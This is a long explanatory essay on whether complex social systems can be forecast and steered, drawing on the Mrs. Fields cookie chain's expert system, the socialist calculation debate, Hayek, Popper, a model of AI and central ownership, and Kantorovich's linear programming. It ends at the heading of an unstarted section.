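# Can complex social systems be forecast and steered? Planning, large data and emergent behaviour

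## What the dispute is about

Governments, companies and planning agencies try to predict what large numbers of people will do and to direct them towards chosen goals. They gather knowledge about the society or business, build it into rules and models, and act on the results. Since at least 1920, economists have argued about how far this can succeed, and ecologists, engineers, sociologists and computer scientists have joined them. Critics say that people react to one another and to the plan in ways that no planner can foresee. Defenders point to plans that work, and expect large data and artificial intelligence (AI) to make more plans work.

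### The Mrs. Fields cookie chain

Debbi Fields opened a cookie shop in Palo Alto, California, in 1977. Her husband Randy, an economist who had studied statistics and AI, wanted to open a thousand more. She was unwilling to open even a second, he recalled in Perishable Pundit's *Pundit’s Pulse Of The Industry*, because she could not be in every store to make sure the staff did things her way. He thought software could solve this. He wanted a "human Xerox machine", as he put it in Power's interview *Randy Fields* (2004), that would place a copy of his wife in every shop. The company wrote its own system and began installing it in 1985 on Tandy TRS-80s, an early microcomputer. A year later the chain had 350 stores, all company-owned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*.

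Headquarters in Park City, Utah, used the system to run the shops hour by hour. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), it prescribed when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The paper also quotes Debbi Fields from 1987: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Randy Fields later told Power that managers received "suggestions", and that the point was to free them from paperwork so that they could look after customers. The two accounts do not quite match, since a manager can turn down a suggestion.

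The forecasting itself was simple enough to write down. Fields, Quinn and colleagues (1995), in *Business demand projection system and method*, a patent with a 1989 priority date, start from a "day model", a record of how trade runs on a certain kind of day. For each product the model holds a curve, which gives the share of the day's sales that falls in each interval, down to a quarter of an hour. The program projects a total for the day and spreads it along the curve. Suppose the total is 400 cookies and the curve puts 5% of sales in the quarter-hour after noon: the shop should then have 20 ready. During the day the program compares actual sales with the projection and, when the gap passes a set threshold, shifts the figures for the remaining intervals. Afterwards it updates the curve, interval by interval:

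new value = w × latest actual value + (1 − w) × old value

The weight w sets how quickly older data lose their influence on the curve. One unusual Tuesday barely moves the curve when w is 0.1, but moves it most of the way to that day's value when w is 0.8. Statisticians call this exponential smoothing, and it was a standard technique well before the 1980s.

The shops were centrally controlled but did not all bake the same things. Randy Fields told Perishable Pundit that milk chocolate sold poorly on the east coast and well on the west, and that one store sold brownies where another sold muffins, so he built those differences into the software. According to a company history, *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*, store managers spent about five minutes an hour at the computer, plus some time before and after work, and in 1988 a headquarters staff of about 130 looked after some 500 stores.

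In 1987 the company made a profit of 18.5% on sales of $87 million. In 1988 it lost $19 million and closed 85 stores. It recovered, then lost $87.2 million in 1991, mostly because of the costs of expansion. In February 1993 its lenders agreed to take 79.1% of the company in exchange for writing off $46 million of debt, as the Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) reported, and Debbi Fields stepped down as chief executive.

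Debbi Fields blamed the company's troubles on property. In the Los Angeles Times' *Forever Chipper*, she said that from 1986 the company had relied on the opinion of real estate scouts and opened stores "where there were no customers", paying for the rent and improvements with borrowed money. Traffic in some malls was also falling. *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc* adds the recession and her long refusal to franchise. Michael Coles, who ran a rival cookie chain, said his own firm had never had a losing year. If he was right, the recession cannot be the whole explanation, though a competitor is not a neutral source. None of these explanations involves a bad hourly forecast, so the software may well have scheduled the baking well while the company lost money on its leases.

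### The vocabulary

The Fields system was an expert system, a program that stores what a specialist knows, often as if-then rules, and uses an "inference engine" to apply the rules to the case at hand. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described the people who build such systems as knowledge engineers, who acquire experts' knowledge, represent it in a program and use it to reason through hard practical problems. Businesses took up the idea quickly. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* counts 440 systems in use, nearly all from papers that appeared after 1985. Firms seldom publish accounts of systems they have dropped, so the count is a better measure of enthusiasm than of success.

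Knowledge engineering also has a wider sense, which is collecting what people know and encoding it in rules, models or databases that can make or guide decisions, in order to steer an organisation, an economy or a society. The dispute over planning is about this wider sense. Examples include a ministry that surveys every factory and computes output targets, and a retailer that sets its orders from till receipts.

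Some knowledge is hard to collect in one place. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder uses but cannot fully put into words. At a training session in 1981, for example, each Mrs. Fields manager could pick out the cookies he had baked from a pile of everyone's. Other knowledge is easy enough to state but scattered among many people, each of whom knows a few facts about a particular place and moment. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this dispersed knowledge central to his case against planners.

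A complex social system consists of many people or organisations that react to one another, so nobody can infer how the whole will behave from studying each member separately. In *Uncertainty in the Design and Maintenance of Social Systems*, the engineer Bulleit distinguishes such systems from complicated ones, whose parts interact but seldom produce surprises. He adds that an engine designer can build a prototype and run it until it breaks, but nobody can do that with a society.

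Emergence is the appearance of patterns in a whole system that arise from interactions within it and that nobody designed. The usual examples are prices, fashions, panics and social norms. A dying shopping mall is another. Shops and shoppers attract each other, so a few departures can set off more, although no one has decided to close the mall. The cookie chain Mrs. Fields was among the last tenants of one such mall, Anaheim Plaza, and Debbi Fields told the Los Angeles Times that a small cookie store can't make money as a mall's anchor.

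Forecasts of such systems vary in how specific they are. A forecaster can try to predict how many cookies one shop will sell on Friday, or only that Fridays will be busier than Mondays. Hayek called the second kind pattern prediction, which gives the general features of an outcome without the particulars. Steering is deliberate action to move a social system towards a chosen outcome, whether by command, incentives, rules or feedback. In central planning, a single authority decides what people are to produce or do and passes down targets or prices. Forecasting and steering interfere with each other when people learn of a forecast or rule and change their behaviour because of it, which social scientists call reflexivity.

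Finally, resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. A steady system is easily mistaken for a resilient one, and Mrs. Fields looked very steady in its 1987 accounts.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that emergent behaviour defeats planning may mean any of three things.

Skeptics of forecasting argue that detailed predictions of complex social systems fail because small differences grow and the people inside the system keep learning. Defenders answer that data and computation keep improving the forecasts, and that many decisions need only an average or a general pattern.

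According to the override claim, steering fails even when the planner has good information, because people evade the rule, game the target or adjust until the old outcome returns. Defenders of steering reply that planners don't have to foresee each reaction if they watch results and correct quickly, or set incentives so that people's own reactions serve the goal.

Those who make the fragility claim accept that control can work, perhaps for decades, but argue that it uses up the slack and variety the system would need in a crisis. Defenders of planning answer that planners can deliberately add reserves, just as they remove waste, and that systems without a planner also collapse.

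One of these claims can be true when another is false. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting the weather, so the forecasting claim could be true and the override claim false. Astronomers, by contrast, make excellent forecasts of things they cannot steer. The strongest form of the override claim, that steering never works, is also hard to reconcile with the fragility claim, because control has to work for some time before it can weaken a system.

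Krakauer (2019), in *Emergent Engineering*, addresses all three. He works at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, and asks why the societies that reached the moon have done so badly at stabilising economies or curing cancer. Classical engineers, he argues, rely on near-faultless parts, few degrees of freedom, and a working range in which effects stay proportional to causes. They can create these conditions in a rocket, but cells, traders and nations fail often, adapt constantly and tend to operate near tipping points. His historical evidence is thin, since he compares famous triumphs with famous disappointments and leaves out the routine successes of public administration. He still thinks steering is possible, and recommends changing the incentives under which people act, tolerating many individual errors, and aiming at a good spread of outcomes rather than one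 optimum. His position on the override claim is therefore close to that of the defenders, although he is one of the better-known critics of planning as engineering.

### A century of argument

Ludwig von Mises opened the socialist calculation debate in 1920. He argued that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods such as machines have no genuine market prices, and that a planner without those prices cannot allocate the goods efficiently. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself and so direct an economy efficiently. Hayek shifted the debate to knowledge in 1945, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", by arguing that the knowledge such a board would need exists only in scattered pieces and that no one person ever has all of it. Economists later learned to write a production plan as a linear program, the problem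 of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear limits, and computers made it possible to solve large ones. In the 1960s Lange argued that computers had answered the objection that the calculations were too hard. Large data and AI have since reopened the dispute about knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that powerful AI can turn much local know-how into something that a headquarters can own and process, which would weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

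Mrs. Fields is an odd case. The private firm bought its flour and sold its cookies at market prices, but internally it practised something close to what Hayek thought unworkable for a nation.

### Target, horizon and tool

Could people override the plan at Mrs. Fields? It depends on which plan one has in mind.

The baking schedule depended on forecasting how many cookies strangers would buy in one shop within the next few hours. Individual whims largely cancel out in such a total. Customers never saw the forecast, and would have had no reason to defeat it if they had. Mistakes cost little, because the company already gave away any cookie more than two hours old, and the program could correct itself the same afternoon. Headquarters also had strong control over the baking, since it employed the bakers.

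Choosing sites had none of these advantages. The company had to predict how many people would walk past a spot for years to come, which depended on other shopkeepers, the economy and where Americans would want to spend a Saturday. A lease ties up money for years, and the company could not make shoppers come to Anaheim Plaza or other tenants stay. It forecast demand by the quarter-hour, but within a few years it was closing stores by the dozen.

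Randy Fields compared good management software to a thermostat or an autopilot, in which sensors and processors make the decisions and "the humans just set the strategy". The comparison is fair for the baking schedule, but it weakens when the people under control have a stake in the reading. A store manager who knows the forecast and whose bonus depends on matching it can do so by pushing free samples on a slow day. Fields himself limited the comparison in the same conversation with Power, saying that non-routine decisions were the ones humans were best equipped to make, though he thought them rare enough that firms could do without most of their managers.

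Long-range forecasts can be easier than short-range ones. Next year's births in a country are easier to predict than tomorrow's births in one hospital, because chance variation averages out more in the larger total. A longer horizon makes a forecast less accurate when it gives people time to adapt, which matters more for some targets than for others.

Tools differ just as much. An auctioneer does not know, or need to know, what the goods are worth to each bidder. She sets rules that lead self-interested bidders to reveal it. Krakauer offers auctions and vaccines as examples of working with a complex system. A vaccine supplies very little immunity itself and provokes the body into making the rest. Tools like these work through the system's reaction, so there is not much left to override, but the designer cannot choose the exact result. An auctioneer can expect the goods to go to someone who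 values them highly, but cannot say in advance who that will be.

### Kinds of evidence

The Mrs. Fields story is a case history and, like most, lacks a control, since no otherwise identical chain sold the same cookies in the same malls without the software. Case histories of firms and states show what happened at full scale, with real money and real resistance, but leave a lot of room for argument about causes. Controlled experiments give much better evidence about causes, but usually involve only a few hundred or a few thousand people for a short time.

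Prediction contests test the forecasting claim most directly. Organisers give many teams the same data, hold back the outcomes and score the predictions, often by explained variance (R²), the share of the variation in outcomes that a model predicts. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. If every team scores low, those data and methods were not enough, but others might be. Simulation takes fewer resources. In an agent-based model, many simulated actors follow rules and the researcher observes the overall outcome. This can show that a mechanism is able to produce a panic or a segregated city, but not that it did so in any actual case.

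A proof that a planner can or cannot compute an efficient plan is only as good as its assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions. Evidence on the fragility claim comes largely from outside the social sciences, from forests, fisheries and power grids, where managers have suppressed small disturbances for decades and recorded what followed. Forests don't contain people who know about the management plan, so their history provides much less evidence on the override claim.

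## Arguments about what planners can know

### Goods that have no price

Critics and defenders of planning disagree about which facts a planning office cannot collect. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that a socialist state would lack prices for the goods used to make other goods, such as machines, coal and rails. The state would own all of these, so nobody would buy or sell them, and goods that nobody exchanges have no price. He allowed that the state could still learn a good deal about what people want, because citizens would swap their rations. If one cigar regularly fetched five cigarettes, the administration would know how they valued the two.

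Mises gave the example of a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. To find out whether the saving exceeds the cost, a planner has to put everything into one unit, because she cannot subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work. Money prices solve the problem, and Mises thought nothing else did. He rejected hours of labour as a substitute unit. Two products might each take ten hours of work, including an hour to dig up each unit of a raw material, but one might contain two units of the material and the other only one. A planner who counts hours would treat the products as equal, although the first uses more of a material that nature supplies in limited amounts.

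One obvious response to Mises is to let state firms trade with one another. He considered a coal syndicate that supplies an iron syndicate, and answered that no price can form unless each syndicate owns what it uses, which would no longer be socialism. He asserted this more than he argued for it, and needed to explain more fully why people without property would bargain badly. Managers who don't own their mines can still haggle, as managers in large companies do every day. Lange's later proposal for a price-setting board relied on much the same gap in Mises's argument.

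He also conceded that planners could do without calculation in an economy where nothing changed, since they could keep repeating what the old market economy had done. But he thought no real economy stood still, and Hayek made that point the centre of his own case.

### Scattered, unspoken and undiscovered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, conceded that if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, the best use of the resources would follow by logic. He objected that nobody ever has all this knowledge.

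Much useful knowledge is not scientific. A shipper makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. An estate agent knows which flats are free this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Hayek called this "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". It goes out of date quickly, and often only one person has it.

Planning is harder because conditions keep changing and plans have to be revised. National totals make it look more feasible to run a plan for years without revision than it is, because they vary much less than the details do. Hayek argued that supplies stay steady because people keep stepping in, with one supplier taking over at once when another fails to deliver, and not because random ups and downs cancel out in the totals.

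The shipper and the foreman also can't just send in their facts as statistics. To produce a total, a statistician lumps together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. A ministry may know that the country holds 40,000 tonnes of cement but not that the bags nearest the building site got wet. So Hayek wanted to leave the decision to the person on the spot. That person still has to know something about the rest of the world, and prices supply that information in a very short form. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise on it. Few of them know, or need to know, whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

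Hayek used the same reasoning against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had written that by valuing the goods they buy, consumers also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that the first valuation implies the second only for someone who also knows all the conditions of supply. In real economies, some people know how consumers value goods and others know the conditions of supply.

Hayek's argument is weaker than an impossibility proof. He granted that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the market, and that price adjustments are probably never perfect. He concluded that nobody had yet designed an alternative that preserved certain features of the market valued even by its opponents, such as the freedom to choose one's own work. A new technology could in principle make such an alternative possible.

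Hayek took a harder line in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He argued that some of the relevant facts come to light only because people compete. Nobody would hold a race if they knew the winner beforehand. In the same way, rival producers find out which goods are scarce and how much they are worth, which textbooks treat as given. He added that people could not list most of their skills for a government agency. These skills consist largely of an ability to notice opportunities, and people can use them only once prices have shown where to look.

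A planner could in principle collect scattered facts, and might learn unspoken skills by watching people at work, but facts that competition has yet to bring out are not there to collect. This is Hayek's strongest point against planning, and also the hardest to test. He admitted that an observer could measure how well competition discovers things only by already knowing what there was to discover. He thought one could still compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and that the history of civilisation showed that competition works better, but he did not go through the cases.

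### Organised complexity

Hayek (1974) turned from planning to forecasting in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his Nobel lecture, which he gave during an inflation that he blamed on the advice of most economists. He borrowed a distinction between organised and unorganised complexity from Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation. In unorganised complexity there are very many elements, but a scientist needs to know only how often each property occurs among them, not the facts about each one. A life insurer, for example, needs to know what share of sixty-year-olds die in a year, but not who they are.

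In organised complexity the outcome also depends on how the elements connect. Suppose each of ten banks has lent a million to another bank in the group, has borrowed a million from a different one, and will fail if it loses the million it lent. If the loans form two separate rings of five, one bank's failure causes its lender to fail, then that bank's lender, and so on until all five banks in the ring have failed. If the loans form a single ring of ten, one failure brings down all ten. The balance sheets are the same in both cases, so every average and frequency computed from them is the same too. A regulator would need a list of who owes whom to tell the two cases apart.

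Hayek concluded that predicting particular events in a complex social system requires full information about each of its elements, and that without it a scientist can make only pattern predictions. He compared this to watching a ball game between evenly matched players. If we knew the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result, but we never will. We can still tell very soon which game they are playing and what sort of moves to expect. Such predictions have content because they can fail, as when a spectator who expects football sees a player run the length of the pitch with the ball under his arm.

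Hayek said that modern computers should make it easy enough to put the data into the formulas, and that the real difficulty was getting the data. Machines that gather facts might therefore answer his objection, but faster computing alone would not.

Mrs. Fields could schedule its baking from frequencies alone, but the fate of a mall depended on connections. Hayek also accepted rough forecasts of national totals. In his 1968 lecture he called macroeconomic regularities valuable as rules of thumb where nothing better was available.

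Still, appealing to pattern prediction can protect a weak theory from criticism. Hayek's example in his Nobel lecture was unemployment, which he blamed on wages and prices that were out of line with one another. He admitted that the rival theory, which attributes unemployment to too little total spending, was probably the only one with strong quantitative support, but he called it false. He said that economists could not test his own explanation statistically, although it would be refuted if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, and unemployment did not follow. A reader can accept his view of the limits of precise forecasts and still wonder why his explanation deserves more trust than the one with quantitative support.

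### Popper's argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper, Hayek's friend and colleague at the London School of Economics, thought he could show by logic alone that long-range social forecasting is impossible. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist can foretell its course. He had Marx particularly in mind. The argument is short:

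1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends most on its second premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that anyone who could predict what we will know in the future would know it already. Popper meant this to cover machines as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

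Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's proof relies on a trick. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now, so nobody can have it now, but the definition cannot show that there will be any. The essay compares him to a professor who tells his class that they are bound to miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This objection seems right, though it does Popper less damage than it first appears. The essay treats it as a good bet that future discoveries will shape history, and almost anybody would agree, so Popper's conclusion remains very likely even though he hasn't proved it.

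Even if the argument is sound, it rules out a complete forecast of history, not all knowledge of the future. Early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. People can also forecast what others will learn. A teacher can say fairly well in September what her pupils will know by June. Many other targets, such as next Friday's cookie sales, hardly depend on discoveries. The argument is stronger for long-range forecasts and for those that a single invention could overturn. A planner in 1890 who projected a city's need for stables forty years ahead would have been badly wrong even with a perfect census of horses.

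Popper had a separate argument that bears more directly on planning. Scientists normally make conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". They can make unconditional predictions about the distant future, such as the date of an eclipse, only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Societies, unlike the solar system, don't meet these requirements, so people who extend a social trend into the future are relying on conditions that may change, such as peace or the absence of a pandemic.

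Popper still favoured government intervention, in the form of what he called piecemeal social engineering, where planners change one institution at a time, watch what happens, and correct it. This requires only conditional predictions. He objected to "utopian" engineering, which tries to remodel the whole of society from a blueprint, because so many things change at once that nobody can trace causes and effects. Unexpected results then force the planners to improvise, and a government with enough power to impose the blueprint tends to silence the critics who could have reported the damage. Popper's position on the override claim is therefore close to that of the defenders of steering.

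The line between piecemeal and utopian engineering is less clear than it sounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his two books on the subject during the Second World War. He later became an outspoken opponent of Soviet communism. If Popper could misclassify those experiments, an official could easily do the same with a favourite project.

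### A model in which knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive Hayek's conclusion, then ask what happens when AI changes the premise. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might, for example, run two cafés in a chain. The parties first settle who owns each café's premises and ovens. Each then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they might have joined the venture.

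Ownership determines what a manager could earn if talks with headquarters broke down, so a manager who owns her ovens has more reason to study local tastes. But headquarters can run the cafés as one system only if it owns both. Two parameters describe this trade-off. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which running the cafés jointly raises the return on a manager's effort. The autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the return that she could get on her own.

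The comparison takes only a few lines. Let v be the return on a little more effort when the manager works with headquarters and one café. Three parties can arrive in six orders. In two of them she comes last and joins a complete team, which gives her the same incentive whoever owns the ovens. In one she joins headquarters alone. In the remaining three she has to work by herself, because the model does not let the managers team up without headquarters. Leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, her incentive is:

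- λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own

Headquarters itself never has a weaker incentive when it owns the cafés. So central ownership certainly yields more if λv/6 is greater than v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the return alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the return on her effort by more than 60%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig introduce Hayek's argument by adding local knowledge as a further asset, without which a café is worth nothing. Suppose this knowledge cannot leave the manager's head. Even if headquarters owns both sets of ovens, it gains nothing from the second café while it is dealing with the first manager alone, because it lacks the knowledge that makes the second café useful. The multiplier therefore drops out. Central ownership removes the manager's fallback without giving headquarters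 any more incentive, so local ownership is better for any λ, as Hayek concluded.

AI changes the result in two ways. It can codify what the manager knows, for example from sales records or from recordings of skilled people at work. The knowledge can then move to headquarters along with the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. AI also lets headquarters process more. For a chain with N cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K at a time, and with managers who are all alike, central ownership yields more if

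λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket comes to about 1.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 25 cafés, λ must exceed about 4.8, which is a demanding requirement. If it can keep track of all 100, λ need only exceed about 1.2. The threshold rises with the number of cafés, reaching about 12 for a chain of 1,000 with capacity for 100. A national economy has far more units than any café chain, so an increase in capacity that greatly helps the chain may do little for a ministry.

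Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still be the better arrangement when λ is below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers', so failing the test does not mean that an industry should decentralise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any industry, so their model gives the direction of AI's effect but not its size. They also assume that λ stays the same however many cafés headquarters coordinates, an assumption they describe as quite strong.

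The evidence offered for the model is mostly about business concentration. In American retailing, the share of the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger. This fits the model only loosely, because concentration has many possible causes and a large company can leave many decisions to its branches.

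Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why control might stay local. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as the ability to read a face. Rare cases leave little data to learn from, and some people have unusual tastes. Distance can also make central control impractical. A rover on Mars, for example, has to act for itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Contracts between machines would be incomplete, so local AI agents might need the right to act when something unforeseen happens. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge even where a machine would do as well. Headquarters can also share its knowledge, which could make a local manager competent to decide things she used to refer to headquarters. They expect these reasons to apply to a shrinking share of the economy, though they think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

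### What more data leaves standing

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that a retailer such as Walmart, with detailed sales data and machine learning, can know about Hayek's own examples, the shipper's half-empty journey and the shopkeeper's surplus stock, better than the person on the spot. They seem to be right about this. Hayek said that such knowledge could not enter statistics because the statistics of his day were totals, which leave out differences of place and quality. A till receipt records the item, the shop and the minute of sale. So wherever an activity leaves a record, the objections that there are too many facts and that statistics blur them have lost most of their force. The objection about unspoken skill has lost some of its force, since programs can learn from examples that no one has turned into rules.

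Faster data also helps a planner, but only up to a point. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, restates Hayek's list of what a planner cannot retrieve, including people's opportunities for innovation and their availability to work. He adds that this information changes constantly along with economic activity. A planner with live data can keep up with changes in stock levels, but no database contains an opportunity that a baker has half noticed and will act on only if the shop next door falls vacant.

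The economist Daron Acemoglu made a related point in a June 2023 column for Project Syndicate answering people who hope that AI will make socialism work. He argued that Hayek was mainly concerned with adaptation to change, and so with the creation of information as much as its use. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, relies on the same distinction. He argues that AI handles information, whereas much economic knowledge arises only when a person faces a choice. In an example he borrows from the economist Lynne Kiesling, hardly anyone could say out of the blue what they would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, but someone who has just walked five miles on a hot day and sees one for $1.49 finds out.

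Davidson's example proves less than he wants. The café needs to know roughly how many cans it will sell on a hot Saturday, not what this particular walker would pay. Davidson agrees that a program with weather data and past sales might forecast that number. Walkers who decide separately are a case of unorganised complexity, where frequencies are enough for a forecast.

New products are a much better case for Davidson, who argues that AI looks backward because it trains on past data, while entrepreneurs notice what nobody has noticed before. He relies partly on a 2023 finding that language models do not generalise beyond their training data. That finding no longer holds up well, since AI systems now produce results that were in nobody's data. But while a proof can be checked on the page, nobody can know from earlier records whether people will pay for a new kind of drink. Somebody has to put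 it on sale. As Zou (2025) writes in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, "Prediction is not discovery". A planner can also run trials, and AI may suggest better ones, but she would choose them all herself, whereas a market has many rivals who each back a guess that the others think foolish. A state could pay for rival trials and let the results decide between them, but it would then be using competition to discover things, as Hayek advised.

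Dishonest reporting is a separate problem that more data doesn't remove. Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for planning in areas such as logistics and monitoring, but doubts that people will reveal what they know. A factory manager who expects the centre to turn her reported capacity into next year's target has a good reason to understate it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves this problem out because it assumes that headquarters has any knowledge that can be transferred. A meter on the machine would reduce the centre's reliance on the manager's report, but it would also bring the surveillance that Zou warns about, and she may learn to manipulate the readings.

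Acemoglu's other objection, in the same Project Syndicate column, is that a planner who had the facts may not use them well. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, Acemoglu writes, and used it to take as much grain as possible. On this account, the famine is evidence that solving the knowledge problem would not make central planning safe, though it does not support Hayek's argument about knowledge, since Stalin did not lack it. Acemoglu also worries about private power. The leading AI companies are themselves in the business of centralising information, so he thinks decentralisation may now need regulation, which people have long used Hayek's essay to oppose.

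The remaining argument is Mises's, about prices. Davidson uses an idea from the economist Murray Rothbard to explain why companies can plan and nations apparently can't. A company can put a sensible internal price on a part only if someone outside trades that part. Each time it absorbs another supplier it may lose an outside price, and a single firm that owned everything would have none. Davidson's example is General Motors, which gathered local information at the centre but still found, in the downturn of 1924, that it had no reliable figures on sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, then made dealers report their sales and hired an outside firm to count new registrations. Davidson takes this as proof that planners need an external market, but it is at least as good an example of a headquarters fixing its problem by collecting more data.

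Rothbard's point is sounder than the illustration. Every café chain in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model can look up the price of flour, and needs to, because the parties divide a surplus of money. A planner who owned all the mills and bakeries could have a perfect record of every sack of flour but no market price for any of them. She would have to calculate prices from the quantities, a job Lange wanted to give to a computer.

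## Whether a plan can be computed

### Lange's two answers

Planners who have no market prices for machines and coal could, in theory, calculate prices for them. The economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that simultaneous equations can describe a socialist economy in equilibrium, and that the solution gives a price for every good. In the 1930s Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins objected that there would be thousands of equations or more, which nobody could solve in practice.

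Lange answered that a planning board could balance supply and demand by trial and error, without solving equations. It could start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat this until the shortages and surpluses disappeared. If factories order 12 million tonnes of steel and the mills offer 10 million, the board raises the price, some factories switch to other materials, and the board checks again the next month. Lange later admitted that he had assumed the process would settle.

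In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), Lange gave Hayek and Robbins a shorter reply. He asked "so what's the trouble?" and said an electronic computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He now described the market itself as an old-fashioned computing device, and a poor one. It adjusts slowly, its prices can overshoot or never settle, and each price change on the way makes some people richer and others poorer. He still saw a use for it, because some problems would be too large for any computer and because planners in socialist countries would have to check their forecasts against actual sales of consumer goods. His figure of "less than a second" was a guess, since he didn't estimate how much arithmetic a national plan would need.

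### Kantorovich's machine shop

Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician at Leningrad State University, had already found a form of the planning problem that a person or a machine could solve. The laboratory of the Plywood Trust had brought his institute a production problem, and he noticed that many other problems had the same structure. The English translation of his 1939 report, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), begins with the example of a small machine shop that makes an item out of two parts. Each machine can make either part, or spend part of the day on each.

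| Machine | Number in the shop | First parts per machine per day | Second parts per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Turret lathe | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Automatic turret lathe | 1 | 30 | 80 |

If every machine makes the two parts in equal numbers, the shop finishes 77 items a day. To do better, the planner has to compare what each machine gives up. In the time a milling machine takes to make one first part, it could have made 2 second parts. A turret lathe could have made 1.5, and the automatic lathe 2⅔. So the turret lathes should make only first parts (60 a day) and the automatic lathe only second parts (80 a day). The milling machines fill the gap. Let a be the number of machine-days they spend on first parts, out of three. The two totals have to match:

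60 + 10a = 80 + 20(3 − a)

This gives a = 2⅔ and 86⅔ items a day, or 86 whole ones, from the same machines.

The solution also puts a value on each machine. Count a finished item as worth 1, so that the values of the two parts add up to 1. The milling machines make both parts, so a day spent on either must be worth the same, and 10 first parts must be worth as much as 20 second parts. A first part is therefore worth ⅔ and a second part ⅓. It follows that one more day of machine time is worth:

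- 6⅔ items on a milling machine (10 × ⅔)
- 13⅓ items on a turret lathe (20 × ⅔)
- 26⅔ items on the automatic lathe (80 × ⅓)

These are shadow prices, the amount by which one more unit of a scarce input would raise the total. Adding a fourth milling machine to the equation above raises output by 6⅔ to 93⅓, matching its shadow price. The values hold only for limited changes, though. A second automatic lathe would add about 22 items rather than 26⅔, because one of the two would have to spend some time on first parts, which it makes relatively badly. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (Kantorovich, 1975), he recalled that he first used these numbers only as a step towards the solution and saw their economic meaning soon afterwards.

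Mises held that a machine nobody buys or sells can have no price. In Kantorovich's shop, nobody has traded a lathe, yet a day of its time has a definite value, which the manager can compare with the cost of a repair. So Mises was wrong to think that only exchange can produce such numbers. But the value is measured in finished items, and someone had to decide beforehand that the shop should aim to produce them.

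A linear program has the same structure at any size:

maximise v·y, subject to C·y ≤ x

Here y lists the quantities to produce, v the weight on each product, C the amount of each input that a unit of each product uses up, and x the inputs available. A product that can be made in several ways has a separate entry in y for each.

Such prices could also let a planner leave decisions to others. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, explains Kantorovich's result for an economy in which machines do all the work. A plan meets the conditions for an optimum exactly when there are prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. In the machine shop, a turret lathe on second parts would earn 30 × ⅓ = 10 a day against a cost of 13⅓, so a foreman who cared only about profit would keep it on first parts without being ordered to. But the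 milling foreman earns the same from either part, so somebody still has to tell him to spend exactly 2⅔ machine-days on one of them.

### Shalizi's thousand years

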